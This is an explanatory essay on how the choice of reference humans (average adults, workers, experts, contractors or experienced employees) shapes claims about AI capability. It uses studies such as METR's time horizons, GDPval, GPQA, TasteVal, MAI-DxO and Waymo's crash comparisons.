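# Choosing the human baseline for AI capability comparisons: average worker, expert or new hire

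## What a human baseline is and how reference humans differ

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks as an AI system. Claims that a system is "human-level", "expert-level" or "superhuman" compare it with such a baseline, so they depend on which people took the test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a small trial in which a software fix took the project's own maintainer 5 minutes and an outside contractor 81 minutes. An AI system that makes the same fix has done 5 minutes of human work if the maintainer is the baseline, but well over an hour if the contractor is.

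The *reference human* is the kind of person a baseline stands for, such as a typical adult or a practising radiologist. A *baseliner* is a person researchers recruit to attempt the tasks. Baseliners are often a poor match for the reference human. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain that AI researchers tend to test whoever is easy to find, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowdworkers. They argue that a claim that AI has reached human level holds only for a particular benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and a particular sample of people.

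### Scores and times

A baseline can be a score or a time. To get a score, researchers have people attempt the tasks and record how well they do, most simply as the share of questions they get right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, specialists in the relevant fields average about 70%, and Romero and colleagues put the leading models at 85 to 88%.

Much paid work has no answer key, so graders have to say whose version they prefer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind, built at OpenAI from tasks in 44 occupations. Professionals from each occupation saw an AI system's work beside a human expert's, without labels, and ranked the two. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which graders prefer the AI's work. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47.6% with ties counted as wins. Under this rule, a model evenly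 matched with the experts would score above 50% if there were any ties. For example, if graders called a fifth of the comparisons ties and split the rest evenly, the model would score 60%. Human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

A time baseline fixes the standard and measures how long people take to reach it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid contractors to work on software tasks until they hit a target score, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. It uses these lengths to compute a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which a fitted curve gives the model a set chance of success, usually 50%. The AI system's own speed doesn't affect this measure. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*,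 a page it updates with new measurements. The human times include everything the contractor does while the clock runs. Kwa and colleagues at METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Changing the reference people affects score and time baselines differently. Reviewers gave the maintainer and the contractor full marks for the fix, so their scores would have been equal and only their times differed. If a study replaced its baseliners with people who do everything five times faster, the AI system would pass and fail the same tasks, but each task it passed would represent a fifth as much human time. A time scale has no upper limit, whereas percentage scores no longer distinguish models once they get near 100. In practice, time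 measurements are still limited because people have to complete the long tasks. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Some studies combine time and score. METR also uses RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, which gives people eight hours and records their scores. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well a researcher designs experiments, counts computing time where METR counts working time. If a human expert needs 20 hours on a graphics processor to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3.

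### What "human-level" runs together

One person may do a task better than another because they have more general ability, know the field better, are more familiar with the particular project, have better tools or more time, or try harder. A single figure for "human performance" combines the effects of all these factors.

Most people probably take the phrase to mean general ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), proposes a way to measure this. AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive work, though definitions differ in which humans they mean. The group proposes giving people and AI systems the same tasks in ten areas, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. Its reference humans are a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary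 education, roughly a US high-school diploma. This baseline deliberately includes some knowledge as well as ability, because the group wants to know how systems will cope with real situations, which draw on what people learn at school. Each system is then placed in the distribution of human scores. A system that scores above the median in all ten areas has matched at least half the sample in each, but may still be far below the 99th percentile.

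Romero and colleagues object to measuring against any single point, whether "average person" or "expert". They propose grading each question by the share *p* of the world's population that could answer it, on the scale *L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub> *p*. If the base *B* is 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2, and one that only one person in a thousand can answer is at level 3. Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so they use a language model to estimate *p* by extrapolating from the people who did take the tests. Its estimates came close when the researchers checked extrapolations from subgroups of test-takers to a full sample, but they had no data to check the larger extrapolation from a full sample to the whole world.

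Field knowledge is easier to identify, since a clever adult who never studied chemistry will do badly on doctoral chemistry. GDPval required its recruits to have at least four years of experience in the occupation, and they averaged 14. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers with experience directly related to their tasks, then paid them to each spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. This is a sensible way to get a strong baseline, but it also means that "expert" isn't a fixed level, because the same 24 people would presumably have set a lower baseline before the reading.

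*Context* has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. Kwa and colleagues define it as information that experienced employees use on a task and that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. In their example, the maintainer of a software package is fixing a bug. The maintainer remembers earlier bugs and can guess at the cause, knows the code well enough to find the fault quickly, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. Similarly, a supply teacher may know the subject as well as the regular teacher does but not know which pupils need to hear the instructions twice. The definition excludes ordinary professional knowledge because most outside experts have it. A contractor who has never learned a standard tool of the trade therefore lacks field knowledge rather than context, even if everyone on the project knows the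 tool.

Written instructions can also supply context that a worker would otherwise need to know already. The requests in GDPval give the full context of each task, and the experts who wrote them drew on their own work. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find a figure in the reference files, GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out what it needed. The experts did not have this problem with tasks from their own work. In this respect, GDPval's human baseline looks more like an experienced employee than an outside expert.

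A human baseline can depend heavily on the tools and time the test allows, as well as on who takes it. Microsoft tested its diagnostic system MAI-DxO on 304 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The system diagnosed 85% of them correctly, compared with 19.9% for a panel of 21 doctors. But the doctors were all generalists, and they weren't allowed to use search engines, textbooks or colleagues, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out. Doctors can normally use all three at work. The 19.9% is therefore a fair measure of what generalists can do from memory, but a poor guide to how often a clinic would correctly diagnose a patient with a rare disease.

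One remedy is to give humans and AI systems the same tools. Burnell and colleagues ask that human participants get at least the tools the AI systems will use, though they admit that this fits poorly with a test of intelligence, since few people would say that using a calculator makes someone more intelligent. METR barred AI tools for HCAST, its largest set of tasks, but people attempting RE-Bench had access to them, which may have raised the human scores there. Equal conditions and realistic conditions are different aims, and they can conflict, for example when the real job involves phoning a colleague.

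Readers often cannot tell under what conditions people took the test. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks in a toolkit for testing AI models on images. Only one of the 49 that gave a human baseline stated a time limit for the people tested. For evaluations in chemistry and biology, the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks developers to state how many people took part and what resources they had. If a report calls its baseline "expert", it must also name the field.

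The last factor is motivation, which tends to get the least attention. METR paid its HCAST contractors bonuses for succeeding and for beating other contractors' times. This gave them a reason to abandon a hard task early and move on to one where they expected to earn more. An attempt abandoned for that reason is weak evidence of what the person could have done.

### Four reference humans

Most arguments about baselines concern one of four kinds of person. The middle columns of the table below describe the person. The last column gives the conditions from one study or proposal, because the kind of person doesn't determine conditions such as the time limit.

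| Reference human | General ability | Field knowledge | Context | Tools, time and motivation: one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person or average worker | Typical of adults, or of people in the job | Schooling for the person; ordinary job knowledge for the worker | None for the person; whatever the job has taught the worker | Burnell and colleagues: same instructions and tools as the AI system |
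| Expert | Usually high | High, from advanced training or long experience | Not implied; often none | Jaffe and Sherburn: same computing and time budgets as the models, no AI help with designing experiments |
| New hire or contractor | Skilled | Enough to start work | None | Kwa and colleagues: no AI tools on HCAST, bonuses for success and speed |
| Experienced employee | Varies with the employer | What the job calls for | High | Kwa and colleagues: maintainers fixing their own software as part of their normal work |

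The rows for the expert and the new hire can describe the same person, although people argue as if one had to choose between them. A specialist on the first morning at an unfamiliar company is both, because expertise depends on knowledge of the field and newness depends on context. METR's contractors also fit both rows. METR defines the time horizon by how long a "human expert" takes, and its contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average. The same page advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelance contractor with little or no prior context. The 24 researchers in TasteVal were in a similar position, as they saw only a high-level summary of their problem before they began.

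Skill and context can affect a time baseline in opposite ways. Kwa and colleagues think that their contractors are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the recorded times, but have much less context than the average employee, which lengthens them. It is hard to say how far these effects cancel out, and the answer must differ from task to task. Skill also has no natural upper limit. In a note on the limitations of its time horizons, METR (2026) acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would be faster than its contractors, and that different conventions for human times could change a time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25.

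The right reference human may depend on what the comparison is for. A company may be choosing between an AI system and a freelancer, or between the system and an employee who has been there ten years. A developer may have to decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, and a researcher may want to know whether AGI has arrived.

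## The case for the average person or average worker

Ordinary workers do most of the world's work. When an employer brings in an AI system, the system usually takes over or helps with tasks that someone of typical skill would otherwise have done under everyday conditions and time pressure. The employer wants to know whether the results will be better or cheaper than what the firm gets now. A comparison with the best people in the field doesn't answer that question, because they wouldn't have done most of the work.

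A typical person is also easier to define than an expert. Researchers can define an expert as someone with four years' experience or twenty, and each choice gives a different baseline. "Adults in Brazil" and "nurses registered in Ontario" are populations with known boundaries, so two teams that give the same test to random samples of one of them should get similar results.

### Which average?

The average adult and the average worker in an occupation may be very different baselines. Most adults can't read an X-ray or translate from Finnish, so a system that does either task badly can still beat the average adult and be useless to a hospital or a publisher. The two baselines are much closer for abilities that nearly everybody has, such as remembering what a colleague asked for ten minutes ago.

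"Average" can also refer to the mean or the median. The two are nearly the same when workers produce similar amounts, but the mean is much higher when a few people produce most of the value. Suppose ten inventors at a firm bring in licence fees of £600,000, £200,000, £80,000, £40,000, £20,000, £20,000, £15,000, £10,000, £10,000 and £5,000 a year, for a total of £1 million. The median is £20,000 and the mean is £100,000. An AI system that brings in £25,000 beats the median and outperforms six of the ten inventors. But those six bring in only £80,000, or 8% of the total, and replacing each of them with a copy of the system would raise the firm's income by only 7%.

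This objection to the median worker as a baseline is serious in research, sales or the arts. It is much weaker where workers produce similar amounts. If ten cashiers serve about the same number of customers, the slowest six do nearly 60% of the work. The firm might also run more than six copies, and forty would match its present income if their inventions didn't compete with one another. Output can be added up this way in bookkeeping, but probably not in invention, because forty modest ideas don't make one very good one.

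### A representative sample of adults

Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, which is an unusually careful attempt to define an average-person baseline. The schooling requirement is a compromise, because they also want to see the full range of human ability, which favors sampling as widely as possible. In countries where many adults left school earlier, the requirement puts the baseline above the true adult average. The proposal also does not specify which country or countries the sample should represent.

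People and AI systems would get the same instructions, worked examples, tools and answer format. The group wants the tasks kept private, so that no system has seen the answers in training, and wants an independent party to check the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people but hard for AI, and others should challenge even the most capable people.

Each person and each system then gets a score in each of the ten areas of ability. The simplest method is to combine the results of the tasks in that area. The group also suggests item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability while allowing for the difficulty of each question. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each area.

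The group describes three such profiles. A system below the median in even one area has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median in all ten will probably do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten (level with the top ten people in a sample of 1,000 adults) can match almost anyone in the sample, but the group would want further scrutiny because no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. Beating the best person in every area would be a stronger test, but the group notes that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

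Few people would score above the median in all ten areas. If the ten scores were independent, one person in 1,024 would. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is higher. If the scores followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the share would be one person in eleven. The requirement is therefore much stricter than "as capable as a typical adult", since a typical adult is below the median at several things.

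So far this is a plan for measurement, and the profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. The group thinks good tests are scarce for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). They also say a profile should not replace testing a system on the work it will do. A hospital that wants to know how a system compares with its average nurse would still have to run that comparison.

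### Crowdworkers as a stand-in

For years researchers used crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, as a cheap stand-in for the average human. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a large multiple-choice test with questions from elementary to professional level. Crowdworkers with no special training got 34.5% right, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. The researchers estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%. They used the 95th percentile of real candidates' scores where they could find exam results, such as about 87% for the US medical licensing exams, and made educated guesses elsewhere.

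A model that scored 40% on MMLU would have beaten the crowdworkers and still been very poor at medicine or law. On specialist questions, including GPQA's doctoral science questions, an average-person baseline mostly measures how well people guess. Leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, higher than both human figures, so neither figure helps much in judging a current system.

Crowdworkers can be a poor stand-in for the average person, even when a question needs no specialist training. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people and language models at telling whether "they" refers to one person or several. Native English-speaking crowdworkers got about 69% right, whether or not they claimed expertise in the language, while local students of English who were not native speakers got 80.8%. A model that scored 75% would therefore beat the crowdworkers but not the students. The students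 were not a random sample of adults either, but native speakers should not find this task much harder than non-native students do. Inattention, which the paper mentions as a known risk of crowdsourcing, may explain some of the gap.

Some researchers correct for careless participants by redefining the average. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tests how well people and AI systems learn the rules of small simulated worlds. The researchers recruited 517 people online and collected 20 attempts at each problem. According to the paper, scores varied widely, often because of effort rather than ability. The researchers used the 80th-percentile score on each problem, roughly the fourth best of the 20, to represent the "average engaged human". This may be a fair estimate of what a willing person can do, but it is not an average, and no one person achieved the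 combined result, because each participant attempted only five problems.

### Physicians answering on Reddit

Researchers can find out how workers in an occupation typically perform by looking at work those workers have already done, instead of recruiting them for a test. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, did this with r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where members of the public ask medical questions and volunteers answer. Moderators check the volunteers' credentials. The researchers drew 195 exchanges at random from October 2022, kept the physician's first answer and put the same question to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals compared each pair of answers without being told which was ChatGPT's.

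The evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. They rated 78.5% of the chatbot's answers good or very good and 2.6% less than acceptable, compared with 22.1% and 27.2% of the physicians' answers. The relative gap was wider for empathy, with 45.1% of the chatbot's answers rated empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, downloaded the physicians' answers and was struck by how curt they were. One physician told a worried person that their symptoms did not sound like cancer and that they should "stop googling". Collins thinks that when an AI system outperforms people, the people's mediocrity is often more noticeable than the system's skill. He also points out that benchmarks use the performance of actual humans, but people arguing about whether AI should replace doctors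 tend to imagine an excellent doctor with a lovely bedside manner. If real doctors are often worse than that, a system can be an improvement without being very good.

Collins is right about the inconsistency, but the Reddit answers are weak evidence about doctors in general. They were drawn at random, so they represent what physicians write on r/AskDocs. These physicians were unpaid and writing to strangers, with no medical records, no chance to examine anyone and no responsibility for what happened next. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that a physician who knows the patient may answer differently, and that patients also write about things like prescriptions and test results. A human baseline can be low simply because the people had little time or reason to try. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns about this for tests of dangerous knowledge, where a weak human result can make a model look riskier than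 it is.

The physicians' answers averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211, so the graders may have mistaken length for care. When Ayers and colleagues kept only the longest quarter of the physicians' answers, the preference for the chatbot fell to 62%. Some answers in that quarter were still only about 62 words long, well short of a typical chatbot answer, so the comparison doesn't show which the graders would prefer at equal length. The graders were also co-authors of the study, and nobody checked the answers separately for accuracy.

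Later studies support the result for the forum but not for medical advice in general. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* describes a repeat of the comparison with a large sample of online participants, who also preferred the chatbot. The physicians' answers seemed more hurried and contained less encouragement to follow up. Participants rated answers as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them, regardless of who had. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of real-world advice on drug treatment, physicians outperformed ChatGPT, although their answers were again shorter (a median of 77 words against 186). But the graders recognised the chatbot's answers 209 times out of 210, so their opinion of chatbots could have affected the marks.

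Newer models have a larger lead over the forum. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* reports ratings of answers to Reddit health questions on ten criteria. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro met nine of the ten in more than 90% of ratings, and OpenAI's GPT-5 met seven that often. For replies from users tagged as physicians, at least 45% of ratings were negative on nine of the criteria. Both models date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. This is the relevant comparison for somebody who would otherwise post on Reddit, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a clinic should let a chatbot answer its patients.

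### Average drivers and attentive drivers

Driving is a good case for comparing reference humans because Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has tested its system against two of them. One is the average human driver. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They were involved in 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower.

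The human figure here is a mean. At 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a person driving 10,000 miles a year would have one about every 27 years, so the median driver has none in a given year. A comparison with the median would be useless, and it would leave out the drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers who raise the mean. The public has an interest in the total number of injuries, which the mean determines. This is why Waymo, which wants to estimate how its service affects safety on the roads as they are now, compares its cars with all human drivers.

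An average also depends on the location and the counting method. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, more than three times the rate of 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates are 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix, which are reductions of 90% and 71%. The reductions differ mostly because the human rates differ. Waymo also raises the human rate to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the overall reduction would be about 74%.

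In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, dealt with the reporting problem by filtering the companies' crash reports. It kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own, which is reassuring because the two groups adjusted their data so differently. Results varied more between cities. Waymo's overall crash rate was 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

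Waymo's other reference human addresses the objection that a machine should do better than an average that includes drunk drivers. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) describes a computer model of a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the danger. The company calls it NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". The model uses data from ordinary driving to estimate when a person would react, measuring reaction time from the moment events first depart from what the driver expected. The modelled driver responds quickly to a sudden surprise, such as the car in front braking hard, and takes longer when the danger develops slowly.

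Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested Waymo's system and an attentive human driver in simulations based on ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In 16 conflicts, Waymo's system prevented 12 collisions and the attentive driver prevented 10. The system removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and the attentive driver removed 84%, so the system left a little under half as much risk as the driver did. That is a much smaller advantage than 95%, although the two figures don't measure the same thing. The simulations begin once a conflict exists, so they don't measure how well either driver avoids conflicts. The sample is also tiny, and Waymo had already published the same percentages in 2022, so they describe an old version of its software.

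Scanlon and colleagues say that no such driver exists in the human population. That makes it hard to use the model with real crash data, because calculating a crash rate for attentive drivers requires knowing how many miles people drive while paying full attention, and nobody records that. The model's standard is also adjustable. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares changing the model's response time to choosing a different percentile of human drivers. The paper explains that Waymo gives the modelled driver less time to respond in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than in those with other vehicles, so the system has to beat a quicker human when pedestrians or cyclists are involved.

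British lawmakers have had to choose between similar standards for self-driving vehicles. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked for views on several, including "safer than the average human driver" and "as safe as a competent and careful driver". Some people thought all of the options were too low. Parliament chose a version of the second in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which says the government's safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government published draft principles for comment in *Automated vehicles* (2026).

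The public can reasonably demand careful and competent drivers, but researchers can't randomly sample them from the population without first deciding who qualifies. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) announced a successor to NIEON, developed with the Delft University of Technology, that is meant to represent such a driver. The new model includes the choice between braking and swerving, accounts for uncertainty about what other road users intend, and allows for slowing down before a conflict begins.

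## The case for the expert

A careful and competent driver is better than the average one, but most drivers could meet that standard if they tried. Few people could design a clinical trial or check the plans for a bridge, and those who can have usually trained for years, so anyone who needs such work done is choosing between an AI system and an expert.

In AI research, this comparison also matters for safety. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic considers how much the model could speed up AI development and judges it "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". A typical office worker would be a useless baseline here, because such workers don't do Anthropic's research.

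Experts can also judge what good work looks like. A comparison requires someone to pick tasks that resemble the real job and decide whether an unfamiliar answer is right, and a person who couldn't do the job will often get both wrong.

### Clever people outside their field

*GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023) measured how much knowledge of a field helps people answer difficult questions in it. People who held or were working towards PhDs in biology, physics or chemistry wrote 448 multiple-choice questions. Other specialists in the same field then tried to answer them, as did people with similar training in a different field. The outsiders got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. The specialists got 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards.

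The outsiders were capable and had plenty of time, so most of the gap must come from knowledge of the field, and a search engine did little to close it. The outsiders would presumably have been just as poor at marking the answers. The researchers designed the test this way partly to study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

The expert baseline was also harder for the models of the day to reach. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA, which was better than the outsiders and far worse than the specialists. Researchers who tested only the outsiders could have called GPT-4 superhuman. But OpenAI's o1 overtook specialists on the Diamond subset in September 2024, and in November 2025 Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro on that subset, where specialists average about 70%. Comparing a leading model with specialists on GPQA is therefore no longer very informative.

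### From an occupation to a win rate

Exam questions cover only a small part of what professionals do. GDPval, OpenAI's test of paid work, is meant to cover more of it and relies on experts at nearly every stage.

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. They had GPT-4o label every task listed for an occupation in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting each task by its relevance, importance and frequency. The resulting 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year, include no manual trades.

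Besides experience, the professionals needed a record of promotion, recognition and management responsibility, and they had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. They were more like the people a firm would put in charge of a team than a cross-section of the occupation.

These experts then turned pieces of their own work into tasks. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The average task takes an expert seven hours, and the longest take several weeks. Each of the 1,320 tasks went through at least three human reviews, and reviewers sent tasks back for revision.

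The published results use 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation. Each model attempted each task three times. Three graders from the occupation blindly compared each attempt with the human deliverable, which made nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

Claude Opus 4.1's win rate of 47.6% means it won or tied about 940 of these comparisons. The nine comparisons on each task all use the same human deliverable, so the baseline for a task is one professional's work on one occasion, which may have been better or worse than their usual work.

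The source was sometimes recognizable even with the labels hidden. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader with a view about AI could therefore have favored or disfavored the AI's work.

The graders also had to explain their choices, which is another advantage of using experts. Their explanations show that models lost most often because they hadn't fully followed the instructions. Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and layout, and GPT-5 on including everything requested. Some of the failures were easy to fix. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work carefully and look at its files as images, its win rate rose by about five percentage points.

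Those results date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. OpenAI reported win rates, again counting ties as wins, of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April. At 84.9%, graders prefer the professional's work outright in only about 15% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues note that the test can continue after models overtake people, if researchers replace the human deliverables with those of a strong model. The test would still rank models, but it would no longer have a human baseline.

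GDPval's results don't show that models now do these 44 jobs better than experts do. The test leaves out tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or conversations with other people, and no client changes their mind halfway through. Much of what a firm pays a senior professional for is probably work that the test leaves out.

### Doctors with their reference books

Microsoft has compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians in two studies. The physicians in the 2025 study had to work from memory. A new study, published in *Science* in October 2026 and described in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026), gave the physicians reference materials. They and the system worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

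| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: hard journal cases, no reference materials for physicians | 85% | 19.9% | 65 |
| 2026: very hard journal cases, with reference materials | 83% | 36% | 47 |
| 2026: more typical emergency cases, with reference materials | 80% | 47% | 33 |

Both sets of hard cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. If they were about equally difficult, as the system's similar scores suggest, the physicians did nearly twice as well in the second study. Reference materials are the obvious explanation, but the system and the choice of physicians and cases may have changed too, so reference materials may not account for the full 16 points. Even if they did, most of the 2025 gap would remain.

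The emergency cases are more relevant to most hospitals. Physicians did 11 points better on them than on the journal cases, and the system did slightly worse. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, and a system trained on a vast amount of text has its greatest advantage over a doctor when the doctor has never seen the disease.

A generalist with reference books seems about the right baseline for deciding whether the first doctor should consult the system. Patients with unexplained symptoms usually see a generalist first, and it isn't obvious which specialist they need until somebody has a fair idea of the diagnosis. For the hardest cases, a fairer baseline would be a small team that could call in any specialist it wanted. In a good hospital, specialists see a patient with a baffling illness and debate the diagnosis, and the hospital's success rate on such patients is presumably well above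 36%. For the emergency cases, the natural choice is a doctor who works in an emergency department.

The GPQA outsiders show how much an expert's field can matter. They were experts in other subjects, and they scored only nine points above chance. A researcher who recruits "physicians" or "scientists" and sets questions from every branch of medicine or science will get a baseline between the specialist's score and the outsider's, depending on how often the questions fall within each participant's specialty.

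### The best of several researchers

TasteVal, the test of how well a researcher designs experiments, does more than most studies to ensure that its experts are strong. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They also paid them for background reading, which each person had to write up as a short literature review. This largely removes the objection that the experts were working outside their specialty.

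The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The person or model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment, and a separate AI agent, the Coder, writes all the code, runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8 and isn't told whether the Researcher is a person or a model. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Because every Researcher has the same Coder, a difference in results should reflect the Researcher's choice of experiments and conclusions.

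At least two experts attempted each task, and the researchers used only the best attempt as the baseline. This is much stricter than using a typical expert's attempt. With 24 people and eight tasks, there were three experts per task on average. An AI system as good as a randomly chosen expert from the same pool would beat the best of three such experts only a quarter of the time, because each of the four would be equally likely to come first. The best of *n* randomly chosen experts falls on average at the *n*/(*n* + 1) point of the distribution, which is the 75th percentile for three people and the 90th for nine. Hiring more experts therefore raises the standard even if the added experts are no better on average than the first three.

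Choosing the best human attempt as the baseline also rewards luck, because an expert whose second idea happened to work will look better than an equally good colleague whose fifth did. The models' results don't benefit from luck in this way, since each is an average over six runs per task. Opus 5.5's compute multiplier of 2.3 therefore means that its average performance matches the best human attempt with less than half the processor time. A comparison with the typical expert would very likely have given a higher multiplier. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results differ so much between tasks.

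The choice of measure affects the apparent pace of progress even when the experts stay the same. The leading models' compute multiplier, which reflects how quickly they reach an expert's result, has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, regardless of processor time, and found that models' performance relative to the experts has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

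Besides producing a score to compare against, the human attempts show which good research practices the model lacks. The strongest experts began by measuring how much their results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run). It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. An average worker's attempt couldn't have revealed these gaps, because most people don't know that good researchers work this way.

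But 40 hours of processor time didn't show everything people value in experts. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort the final submissions by originality, from ordinary tuning of known methods to the invention of a new component. Of the 540 AI submissions it labelled, none counted as an invention, and neither did any of the human ones. About 72% of the human submissions combined existing methods, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% changed a component structurally. If a great researcher's value lies mostly in a few original ideas over a career, this baseline hardly measures it.

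### Work that only people can mark

Every TasteVal task has a program that gives a quick and fairly reliable score, which research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function and the data used for checking progress on four of the tasks, the compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant. The experts in the baseline also had the scores available, so the result exaggerates the gap between the model and people working without them. Still, the drop is consistent with what METR has found in other work that is hard to check.

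METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June of that year, found that when progress was easy to check, AI agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement or working out what an adversary would do.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's newer tests of abilities that matter for AI research. METR added some tasks that depend heavily on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use, and METR staff rated the designs.

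Press summaries differ on how well the models did. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that none was good enough to use, but quotes METR's description of Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar". METR's wording is the better guide. It indicates that models made definite progress over the year and that the best is now at about the threshold of usefulness, but it doesn't mean METR would build the evaluation.

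The experts in this task are judges, and the bar is their opinion of what would be useful. This is an expert standard but not necessarily a human baseline. To measure a human baseline, METR would need people to design evaluations under the same conditions, and staff to rate all the designs without knowing where each came from. Many of the human designs might fall below the bar too. Most research proposals by capable people aren't very good, and a model that produced a usable one one time in ten could still be worth having.

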